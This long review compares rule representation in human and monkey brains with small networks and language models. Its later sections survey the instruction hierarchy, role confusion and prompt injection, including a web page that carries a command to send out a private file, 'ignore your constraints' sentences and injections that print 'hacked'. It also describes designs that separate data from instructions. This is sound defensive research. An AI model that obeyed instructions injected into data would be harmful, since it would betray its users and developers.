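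### The dispute over a frontal gradient

Some researchers hold that the frontal lobe is arranged by abstraction, with concrete rules towards the back and more abstract ones towards the front. Zhu and Han review the evidence for this view, including an imaging experiment by Badre and D'Esposito with four tasks of increasing abstraction. The more abstract a task's rules were, the further forward the activity was.

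In this debate, a rule is more abstract if it governs other rules, which is different from being separate from its content. "Press 1 for a triangle and 2 for a circle" is concrete, and "the colour determines which shape rule applies" is one level above it. Both could be represented separately from their content, and so could the "match" rule. A gradient of levels would therefore not imply that rules towards the front of the prefrontal cortex are represented more separately from their content.

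Tasks with more levels are also harder. Zhu and Han report longer response times and larger switch costs at higher levels, so activity further forward could reflect difficulty as well as abstraction. Vaidya and colleagues' result does not fit the simplest version of the gradient well. People had to infer hidden groups of scenes, yet the frontal activity was in the middle of the lateral surface, not at the front.

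Recordings from monkeys are inconclusive. Wallis and colleagues found neurons that coded the rule in every prefrontal region they sampled. These were more common in the dorsolateral region at first (29%, against 16% and 18% in the other two), but during the delay the three regions no longer differed significantly. *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* (2018) found that neurons further forward changed more as monkeys learned to judge whether two stimuli matched. This difference in how much training alters neurons could make the front of the lobe look specialised for whatever difficult rule an animal or person has recently learned.

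## Following a new verbal instruction in people, small networks and language models

Monkeys practise a rule like "match" or "nonmatch" for thousands of trials before researchers record from their neurons. People can apply a new rule seconds after reading it, which is closer to what a language model does with a prompt. *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* describes an experiment by Cohen-Kdoshay and Meiran in which participants read new instructions in each block for responding to a central symbol while ignoring the symbols on either side. Even on the first trial of a block, the side symbols interfered if the instructions linked them to a different response from the central one. An instruction can evidently start to trigger responses before a person has carried it out.

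### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

In *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011) built 64 tasks by combining four semantic, four decision and four response rules. In the task "SWEET, SAME, LEFT INDEX", a participant sees two words, such as "grape" and "apple", and judges whether each thing is sweet. The participant presses a button with the left index finger if the two answers are the same, and with the left middle finger if they differ. The rules depend on one another, since the participant applies SAME to the answers from SWEET.

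Fourteen people practised four of the tasks for two hours. Each of the twelve rules appeared in one of those four. Up to a week later, in a brain scanner, they did the practised tasks and the 60 new combinations of the rules. They got 93% of trials right on the practised tasks and 92% on the new combinations. In a separate, faster-paced experiment with 28 people, accuracy on the first trial of a task was 58% during practice and 71% for new combinations afterwards, which suggests that practice with the rules helped.

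Cole and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify which of the four decision rules was in use from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 35% of the time when trained and tested on new tasks, and 31% of the time when trained only on practised tasks and tested on new ones.

The second test is stricter than the small margin suggests. In the practised tasks, SAME always came with the semantic rule SWEET, so the classifier could have learned to recognise SWEET instead. On the new tasks, such a classifier would score 20%, because SWEET goes with SAME in only three of its 15 new combinations. The 31% must therefore come at least partly from the decision rule. Part of the pattern was already present before the words to be judged appeared. From activity while the instructions were on the screen, the classifier reached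 29% in the left hemisphere but did no better than chance in the right.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the pattern is independent of the instruction's form. Each rule seems to have had one fixed cue, so the classifier might have detected a response to the word "SAME". Cole and colleagues reply that the other rules had similar cues, yet the classifier did not detect the response rules in the same region and detected the semantic rules only weakly. That makes a purely verbal explanation less likely, but a direct test would require paraphrasing the cues.

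In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a later version of the design, with coloured bars and tones in place of words. People got 84% of trials right on new combinations and 88% on practised ones. For each rule, the researchers measured the average cosine between its difference vectors in different tasks, much like the α of the toy model. The cosine averaged 0.22 for logical rules, mainly in frontal and parietal areas; 0.15 for sensory rules, mainly in visual and attention areas; and 0.29 for motor rules, mainly in areas for movement and touch.

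These averages show that a rule changes brain activity in a partly consistent direction whatever other rules accompany it, and that different kinds of rule do so in different parts of the brain. They can't show how nearly additive the underlying code is, because they cover only the regions where the effect was significant, which inflates them, while noise in the scans pushes every cosine towards zero. According to Badre, follow-up work on Cole's design linked the strength of the task representations to how well people performed.

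### Remembering an instruction and being ready to act

A person can remember an instruction without being prepared to carry it out. *Following new task instructions*, a review by the psychologist Marcel Brass and colleagues, argues that people must both understand an instruction and convert it into a "procedural" format that can guide action.

Muhle-Karbe, Duncan and colleagues compared instructions that people only had to memorise with instructions they had to carry out (*Neural Coding for Instruction-Based Task Sets in Human Frontoparietal and Visual Cortex*). Classifiers could decode the memorised instructions only from visual and parietal areas, towards the back of the brain, but could decode the instructions to be carried out from frontal areas as well.

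That comparison leaves open whether preparing to act replaces the memory or adds something to it. In *Frontoparietal action-oriented codes support novel instruction implementation*, González-García, Formica and colleagues (2020) looked for both formats at once. Participants saw four new pairings of a picture with a finger, such as a helicopter with the right index finger. An arrow then showed which two pairings they might need, and after a delay one of the pictures appeared and they responded. Pairings never repeated, so participants could not rely on practice.

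Participants also did two other tasks, which supplied reference patterns of brain activity. In one they carried out new pairings, and in the other they only judged whether a pairing on the screen matched one they had memorised. The researchers then measured how closely activity after the arrow resembled each reference pattern, leaving out whatever the two patterns had in common. Frontal and parietal regions both showed the action pattern, but only the parietal regions reliably showed the memory pattern as well.

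Only the action pattern predicted performance. Among the 26 people tested, its strength correlated at −0.68 with an inefficiency score (response time divided by accuracy), so people with a stronger action pattern tended to be faster and more accurate. The correlation for the memory pattern was 0.06. However, the task used to identify the action pattern resembled the main task more closely than the memory task did. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that the action pattern may therefore include other processes that the two tasks shared.

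In their account, the procedural format binds a stimulus to a response, which makes it closer to a conjunctive code than to a separate rule. But each instruction, such as "helicopter, right index finger", applied to only one picture and left little to abstract, so the experiment is better evidence about readiness than about whether rules are separate from content.

Acting on an instruction may also change what a person remembers of it. *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* studied instructions not to give a particular response to a stimulus. Participants increasingly settled on one permitted response for each stimulus, and this made them worse at recognising the original instruction. They were then acting on an association between the stimulus and their chosen response, which the instruction had not mentioned.

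### Goal neglect

The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues call it "goal neglect" when people understand and remember a rule but don't follow it. Neurologists had long seen this in patients with severe frontal damage. *Binet's Error* describes Duncan's first test for it, in which people saw a rapid series of letters and digits in pairs and had to report only the letters on one side, switching sides at a cue. Many people without brain damage also fail tests of this kind.

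Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 people two tasks with five rules each. Participants had to state every rule correctly before they started. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than 25% of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the person could still state the rule correctly at the end. Scores on the rule tasks correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlation was the same when the researchers excluded rules that people had forgotten.

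The 25% threshold is a loose measure of neglect. Each display allowed about 2.3 seconds for a response, so someone who tried to apply a rule but was too slow would count as neglecting it. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* defines neglect more narrowly, as making no attempt to follow a rule one can state. An accuracy score can't establish whether someone made an attempt.

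People neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules. In earlier work by Duncan's group, this was true even when participants knew that the other rules would not apply in the coming block. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a similar effect during brain scanning. Participants learned either two or four rules for a run, and a cue showed which one applied at each moment. With four rules, they missed more targets and the signal in frontal and parietal regions was weaker. Duncan's explanation, as *Inattention and task switching performance* summarises it, is that people build a "task model" from the instructions, and its parts compete for limited capacity. A rule that loses this competition can still be recalled.

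### Small networks that combine rules

Researchers can control what a small artificial network has learned before it is given a new instruction. Ito and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on their 64 tasks. Each rule had its own input unit, so the networks received no language. Without training, they got 23% of trials right, about the same as guessing. Training on each rule alone raised accuracy on the full tasks only to 32%. Training on pairs of rules raised it to 71%, and combining both kinds of training raised it to 92%.

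The networks therefore had to learn how rules combine as well as the separate rules. The cosine measure of abstraction rose with accuracy during training (correlation 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalise. That may be right, but almost any two quantities that improve steadily with training will be highly correlated.

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) replaced the input units for rules with written instructions. Their network is recurrent, so its activity at one moment feeds into the next. It receives simulated stimuli and produces a movement in some direction. A separate, pretrained language model converts each instruction into a sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence. A trained linear layer reduces this vector to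 64 numbers and passes them to the recurrent network.

The 50 tasks include responding to the stronger of two stimuli, responding to the weaker one, and responding only if two stimuli match. Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 tasks and tested it on the other five, using only their instructions. The table gives average accuracy on the first attempt at an unseen task.

| Source of the task signal | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
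|---|---|
| Arbitrary label for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| Hand-coded description of the task's parts | 88% |

The 39% is the proper baseline because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. SBERT was also trained on how the meanings of two sentences relate, whereas the GPT-2 models were trained only to predict the next word. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, did barely better than a count of the words in the instruction. When the researchers paired the stimuli of one unseen task with the instruction for another, accuracy fell most in the networks that had done best, as expected if those networks were using the instruction.

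One unseen task shows why the embeddings differ. The network must choose the weaker of two stimuli, attending only to the first of two senses. It was trained to choose the stronger stimulus in either sense, but the weaker one only in the second. If "weaker" differs from "stronger" by the same vector in both senses, the embeddings of the three known tasks form three corners of a parallelogram, and the new task's embedding is the fourth. The large SBERT version's embeddings had this arrangement, as did the recurrent network's activity, and accuracy on the new task was 82%. GPT-2 XL's embeddings had no consistent direction for "weaker", and accuracy was 6%.

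Riveland and Pouget also applied the cross-condition test to the recurrent activity for unseen tasks, and the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.61. In the SBERT models, this structure built up gradually through the middle layers, so the language model had organised the rules before the recurrent network received them. With the other language models, most of it appeared only in the linear layer trained on the tasks.

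Single units in the recurrent network still mixed rule and content. One unit's activity grew as evidence accumulated for one stimulus over the other. When the instruction changed from "stronger" to "weaker", the same evidence reduced its activity, even in the unseen task. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar combination of abstract and mixed coding in monkeys.

The 64-number code was also specific to the network that had learned to use it. Riveland and Pouget trained a network to describe in words a task it had worked out from feedback on its movements. A second network with the same design, trained on all the tasks, got 93% right from these descriptions. When it received the first network's 64 numbers instead of the descriptions, it got 31% right.

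These networks had an easier problem than language models do. The instruction arrived through its own channel, so the network didn't have to separate the rule from the rest of its input. The unseen tasks were also new combinations of familiar parts. When Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks from the same family, the large SBERT version's accuracy fell to 71%, about the same as with the hand-coded description. The low scores for GPT-2 don't apply to current models, which are far larger and have had further training to follow instructions.

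Recordings from monkeys suggest a similar way of assembling tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, monkeys did three tasks that shared components. In one, they classified a stimulus by colour and responded along a particular axis. This task shared its colour code in the prefrontal cortex with a second task and its response code with a third. The paper proposes that the brain's representation of the current task determines which codes are used and in what order. The monkeys learned the tasks through training, so the study does not show how words could set up such a sequence.

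### Language models compared with people

Language models can combine familiar rules in new ways too. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a changing stream of tasks that required such combinations, and it reached human-like performance. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that the same ability emerges in large language models trained on ordinary text. Similar behaviour does not imply similar internal states, so the internal states need to be compared separately.

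In both people and models, part of the rule can be detected before the content arrives. Cole and colleagues found it in the left prefrontal cortex while the instructions were on the screen, and a language model forms an instruction vector at the end of a written instruction. The proposal that this vector selects later circuits closely parallels findings from Riveland and Pouget's networks. These could learn an unseen task by changing only their input weights while their recurrent connections stayed fixed, so a new input signal was enough to make the existing connections perform a new task. The evidence for selection in language models is less direct and comes mostly from tracing.

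Rule patterns also transfer in both people and language models, but the experiments usually test different kinds of transfer. Most work on language models tests whether a rule transfers to new content, such as a new word or question. Cole and colleagues tested whether it transfers to new combinations with other rules. The nearest equivalent in language models is Todd and colleagues' vector arithmetic, which worked far better for some combinations of rules than for others. Riveland and Pouget tried similar arithmetic on their task signals, and accuracy was 60% with arbitrary labels and much higher with embedded instructions. A language-model version of Cole's design would train a classifier on a rule in one fixed combination and test it in all the others.

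People and language models also have codes that mix rule with content, and these tend to appear where the system prepares to act. González-García and colleagues' action pattern links a type of picture to a finger. A language model that reads a question before a list marks each matching item as it reads the list. But people can form the link before the stimulus appears, because the instruction has already named the stimulus.

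Goal neglect is only loosely parallel to a model's failure to use what it represents. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe could read an unstated requirement from a state that had almost no effect on the answer. But in goal neglect, people are judged to know a rule because they can state it. A probe's success doesn't show that the model could state the requirement, and probes that predict compliance measure something different from either. A closer test would be to ask a model to restate an instruction it had just broken, and to add rules that the prompt says will not apply, to see whether they cause more failures, as they do in people.

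### Where the comparison breaks down

Cole and colleagues' participants saw each cue for less than a second and then had to remember it. A transformer can attend to the instruction again at every token it writes, as long as the text is still in its context. It therefore doesn't need anything like the sustained prefrontal activity that keeps a rule in mind, and its failures need not come from limited memory. Models use this access. In the PRISM experiments, blocking it made instructions harder to recover from the model's states. People who could reread the instructions as they worked would be a fairer comparison.

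A transformer also has no region that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. The same layers process every token, and which heads seem to carry a rule depends on how researchers look for them. But the brain is less neatly organized than this contrast implies. When Cole and colleagues searched the lateral prefrontal cortex in small spheres, they found none whose activity distinguished more than two of the six pairs of decision rules. Ito and colleagues found sensory, logical and motor rules in a similar order in the cortex and in the layers of a small network. But that network took in stimuli at one end and produced movements at the other, so an order like this was likely from the start.

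The biggest difference is in the measurements. Brain scans are coarse and slow, while researchers can read every value in a language model exactly. The classifier's 31% in people therefore can't be compared with the accuracy that task vectors preserve in models as a measure of how separate the rule is from content. The scans also show only correlations, whereas patching tests for causes. Even a matching geometry would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since Ito and colleagues' networks developed parallel rule directions with only two layers and no language. Any system that has to reuse the same rules in many combinations may develop a similar geometry.

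## How models represent who is giving an instruction

A language model receives instructions in the same input as other text, whereas Riveland and Pouget's networks have a separate channel for them. A developer, a user and the author of a web page may each have written part of that input, and any of them can give the same instruction in the same words. A model could therefore represent a rule well without representing who gave it, and whether the model should follow the rule often depends on who gave it.

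Role tags mark each message as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Reasoning models have another role for the reasoning they write before an answer. The model processes the words between the tags with the same layers and weights whatever their source, so a tag affects those words only if attention heads carry information from the tag to them.

### The instruction hierarchy

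*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a policy for which instructions a model should follow when those from different sources conflict. Developers' system messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally the outputs of tools such as web search.

A model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that doesn't conflict with higher-ranking ones. A car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but ignore an order to sell a car for $1, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. To apply the policy, a model has to work out who gave each instruction and whether the instructions conflict.

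Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They treated every instruction in a web result as conflicting. The resulting model resisted attacks up to 63% better than the same model trained without these examples, and up to 34% better for kinds of attack left out of training. It also refused harmless requests more often on two test sets designed to provoke this mistake.

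OpenAI now calls its version of the policy the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), every instruction has an authority level, as does every policy in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Developers and users can override defaults but not the hard rules at the top. Changing a default such as objectivity takes an explicit instruction, while tone can shift with the context. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, places untrusted data below all these levels, which models should ignore by default.

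Training has moved towards reinforcement learning. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different roles, generating new adversarial examples during training. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 20 points on conflicts after training models to reason about which instruction has priority. These hierarchies still have few levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five and found no earlier published recipe with more than three or four.

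### Conflicts between system and user

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, measured how well six models from 2024 followed the order of priority. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them so that each constraint appeared equally often in both places. A program checked which constraint the answer met. The table gives results for the short versions of the prompts.

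| Model | Meets a constraint given alone | Meets only the system's constraint in a conflict | Same, when the system message adds "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

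Models could get these scores even if they can tell the roles apart. A model that ignored roles and order, and always met one of the two constraints, would meet the system message's constraint about half the time. A score near 10% means that the model usually met either the user's constraint or neither. It might follow the user's constraint because it represents the roles but wrongly gives the user priority, or because that constraint comes last. Repeating the task in both messages lowered the score of five of the six models, so models don't follow the user's constraint merely because it is next to the task. But the user message always came second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its role from that of its position.

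When both constraints were in the user message, all six models also tended to write in lower case rather than capitals and to give longer answers rather than very short ones, at least when the length limit was set in sentences.

GPT-4o pointed out the conflict between the system's and the user's constraints in 12% of its answers. In those answers, it followed the user's constraint less than 1% of the time, the system's 48% of the time, and otherwise neither. This suggests that it had learned that the system outranks the user but often failed to apply that ranking. Llama 3.1 70B pointed out the conflict more often, in 20% of its answers, but in those answers it still followed the user's constraint more often than the system's.

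In the 2026 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues add that appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that models learn this deference from ordinary text during pretraining, and that it may be stronger than what they learn in post-training. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) describes a similar bias in models' answers to medical questions, where the credibility of whoever suggests an answer can outweigh the evidence.

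### Shortcuts that stand in for roles

OpenAI says one reason its models fall short of the Model Spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. This can easily happen when a model is trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. If hostile instructions appear only in user messages, in both training and testing, the model can score well by recognising hostile phrasing without using the message's role.

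Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested for this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' recipe. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as personal investment advice, and the user then made one. The researchers also added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, telling the model to ignore its constraints. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. Training meant to teach the model the difference between roles had made it less sensitive to which role the sentence came from. However, a system message that contradicts itself has no clearly correct response, so the 99.2% isn't simply an error.

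In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no hostile text. In each example, the user's text made sense either as a request or as material for the task in the system message. For instance, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical". This training raised the success rate against one set of attacks from 10% to 90%, but only from 4% to 33% against two others.

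One of the failures suggested that the model had learned a shortcut. It obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, a request that resembled the tasks in system messages during training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs barely changed. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whoever gave them. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the two low scores rose to 96% and 72%.

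The retrained model used a different shortcut and treated whatever came first as the instruction. When general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" preceded the real task in the system message, accuracy on a simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens also made the model worse at keeping to the task. Changing the position numbers of the task's tokens, so that they appeared further from the start, had the same effect without changing any words, so distance alone was enough to cause the failure.

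Wang and colleagues suspect that role tags are too weak a signal, partly because they are rare in pretraining text. Fine-tuning with a gap of 256 or 512 between the position numbers of the system and user messages made models rely less on both shortcuts. Other designs mark every token of untrusted text.

### Predicting which instruction wins

Outputs alone can't show whether a model misidentifies the roles or identifies them correctly but doesn't follow the ranking. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) therefore examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B on 120,000 prompts like those of Geng and colleagues. In some prompts, the system and user messages gave conflicting constraints. In the rest, the user message contained both constraints and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. Linear probes used the last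 token's state to predict whether the answer would meet the constraint from the higher-ranking source, the other constraint, or neither.

The probes scored above 0.89 AUROC in every setting, which Zeng takes as a sign that the model forms its decision early. These scores are less impressive than they look, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes, so a probe can score well by giving the most common outcome a high probability on every prompt. If 80% of answers met the user's constraint, 10% met the system's and 10% met neither, a probe that assigned those probabilities to every prompt would score 0.85. A probe could also do well by detecting which constraint was in which role, since the model is more likely to follow some constraints whichever role they are in.

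The probe directions for system-user conflicts had cosines of −0.02 to 0.03 with those for the social conflicts. The three social directions had cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 with one another. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces. But the social directions are also barely alike, although their cosines are larger than the 0.016 or so that is typical in size for random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. These probes did not find a general representation of "the party with more authority", though the model may still have one.

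Zeng also estimated how much each constraint, through the attention heads, raised or lowered the score of the answer's first token. One constraint raised the score while the other lowered it in 26% of system-user prompts and 16% of majority-minority prompts. In those cases, the system's constraint had the stronger influence only 11% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority's. The model thus registers some system-user conflicts without resolving them in the system's favour. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes FocalLoRA, which aims to correct this by retraining the attention heads that respond to conflicts.

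Finally, Zeng tried to make the model defer to system messages as it does to majorities. The steering vector was the average state for majority-minority conflicts minus the average for system-user conflicts. Adding it increased compliance regardless of who gave the instruction, and the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* suggests that it boosted whichever instruction the model already tended to follow. Random vectors also increased compliance. In the word-count test, the vector shortened answers whether the system or the user asked for at most five words. A vector for brevity would do the same, so the test is weak evidence of a general boost to compliance, but it does suggest that the vector didn't encode whose instruction should win.

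### Probes trained on tags alone

In real conversations, text in user tags tends to sound like a user and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations could identify roles by style alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) avoided this by training probes on the same text in different tags.

They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from pretraining data, none of it conversation, and wrapped each passage in the tags for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the final answer) and tool. They recorded the model's state at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. At each layer they then trained a classifier that gives a token with state *h* a probability for each role *r*:

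P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ_q exp(*w*_q·*h* + *b*_q)

The sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the reasoning role its CoTness, after "chain of thought". They define Userness, Toolness and the rest in the same way.

A probe could have identified roles by their position in the text, because some models place the reasoning before the answer within a single turn. The researchers therefore filled the reasoning slot with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the passages in the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages outside its training set and identified roles in real conversations.

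They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. The table shows how strongly the probes registered each kind of text as the role it was written in, averaged over tokens in the middle layer.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
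| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Reasoning-style text inside user tags had a Userness of only 2%. The pattern held in four models and 200 further conversations, where users' messages still had a Userness of 76–88% inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal states.

### Which cue wins

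The model does represent the tag, contrary to a literal reading of that conclusion. In the probes' training data, every passage appeared under all five tags, so only the tag distinguished the five versions. If the model's states for the words contained no information about the tag, a probe could only have guessed, and would have been right one time in five. The experiments show that style outweighs the tag when the two disagree.

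A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a probe classifies text as "user" or "tool" using a score, with the probability of "user" equal to 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A user tag adds 1 to the score, a tool tag subtracts 1, and text that sounds as if a user wrote it adds 3. On neutral text, the tag determines the classification, because the probability of "user" is 73% with a user tag and 27% with a tool tag. On text that sounds as if a user wrote it, the probabilities are 98% and 88%. The tag changes the score by 2 in both cases, but it changes the probability less in the second because the style has already brought it close to 100%.

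In gpt-oss-20b, moving users' messages from user tags to tool tags lowered their Userness from 99.7% to 87.6%. In Qwen3-30B, Userness was about 20 times Toolness under user tags but only four times under tool tags.

A fairer test of whether the boundary exists would put text in each style inside each kind of tag and train a probe to predict the tag. Training on neutral passages did not penalize the probes for using directions that style also affects, so their results can't show whether some other direction marks the tag regardless of style. A probe for a rule has the same problem when changing the content moves the model's state along the same line as changing the rule.

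A narrower version of Ye and colleagues' claim still holds. Tags and style both move a token's state along the directions the probes learned, so a later layer that relied on those directions would process text that imitates a source's style as if it came from that source.

### Role confusion and successful injections

Ye and colleagues built an attack that exploits role confusion, and it often worked on models that resisted standard attacks. They also tested ordinary prompt injections by having gpt-oss-20b summarise, in 1,000 attempts, a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The command and its tool tags stayed the same, while the text around the command varied. When they grouped the attempts by the Userness of the command's tokens, the injection succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

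Some of the surrounding text claimed a source for the command, and such claims might sway the model for reasons other than Userness. But Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the claimed source. Each 10-percentage-point increase in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. A role probe could therefore help a monitor judge whether a model will obey an injected command, which PRISM's list of instructions does not show.

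Ye and colleagues go further and call role confusion a cause of successful injections. But their experiments changed the text, and the changed wording could have raised Userness and obedience separately. A direct test would shift the model's internal representation of the command along the probe's direction without changing the text, as researchers did with the board in Othello-GPT. The injection attempts also don't show how much the tool tag protects the model, because they all used the same tag.

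### Position and the system role

Position competes with the tag as a cue for the system role, as Wang and colleagues' experiments suggested. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token. Untagged text near the start had a Systemness close to 100%, while the real system message had about 5%. The system message normally comes first in gpt-oss-20b's input, so the unfamiliar arrangement may explain part of the real message's low score. But even with the system message in its usual place, Systemness fell quickly from one token to the next.

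The same probes help predict the failures that Geng and colleagues observed. On 160 of their conflicting prompts, the ratio of Systemness to Userness before the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, whether the user's instruction would override the system's. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.59. Misperceived roles may therefore explain some of the failures, but the prediction is imperfect, so in other cases the model may perceive the roles correctly and follow the user anyway.

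## Designs that separate instructions from data

Language models use style and position as well as role tags as cues to a text's source, and an attacker can imitate a style. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the separation of instructions from data into the model by marking every token with its source in a way that no text can imitate. Ordinary computers have had a similar protection for over 20 years. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and prevent anything in it from running as code.

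### Measuring separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures separation by putting the same extra request, called a probe, either among the instructions or in the data. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The answer, "murder", should appear in the output if the probe is among the instructions, but not if it is at the end of the text, where it is part of what the model has to judge.

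In principle, the score is the average difference between the model's outputs in the two cases. The outputs are too varied to compare directly, so the researchers look for the telltale word:

separation = (items where the word appears only when the probe is in the instructions) / (items where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions)

A second score, utility, is the share of all items where the model answers the probe placed in the instructions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and also answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 20/80, or 25%.

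The two scores have to be read together, because a model can get a high separation score by ignoring most probes wherever they appear. If a model answers a random fraction *p* of probes regardless of their position, its separation score is 1 − *p*. A model that answers only 15% of them would score 85% without distinguishing instructions from data.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 had separation scores between 13% and 73% on 9,160 items. GPT-4 scored 21%, and more capable models in a family tended to score lower, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. The set-up was also ambiguous, because the data went into the user message and developers train models to answer users. GPT-4's score rose to 95% when the prompt identified which block was data, although GPT-4 had helped write the test.

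*Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) presents another benchmark, which shows models a text and four instructions and asks which instruction produced the text. Many models started carrying out one of the four instead. When the incorrect options were unrelated, Mistral 7B named one of the instructions, right or wrong, 53% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Failures included refusals and suggested alternatives as well as attempts to follow an instruction. The failure rate depended heavily on the content of the instructions. One that told the reader to repeat the request before answering led to failure 88% of the time, while several simple one-line requests never did.

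More recent models still often fail to separate instructions from data by default. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) measured separation of 24% for Qwen3.5-9B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B, after correcting a grader that had counted short answers found inside unrelated words. Marking the data in the prompt text raised Qwen's score only to 48%. Frontier models obeyed injected instructions in 31–92% of cases on PIArena, a 2026 benchmark that Penman cites. Some studies also use harder versions of the separation test. *SecOPD* (2026) uses six fixed variants, including ones that tell the model to override its instructions and ones that imitate a completed answer before making a new request.

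### Marking each token with its source

The simplest design adds a learned vector for each role to the embedding of every token, the vector that enters the first layer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, call this method ISE. The application labels each token as system, user, data or output, and the model computes

input vector = token embedding + role vector

If the role vector for data is (0.5, −0.2), a word with the embedding (3, 1) enters the model as (3.5, 0.8) when it is data. Fine-tuning sets the four role vectors and also changes the model's other weights.

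Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary examples, then inserted instructions into the data telling the model to print "hacked". These attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average when special delimiters surrounded the data. Adding role vectors reduced the rate to 34% and hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead. They divide each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

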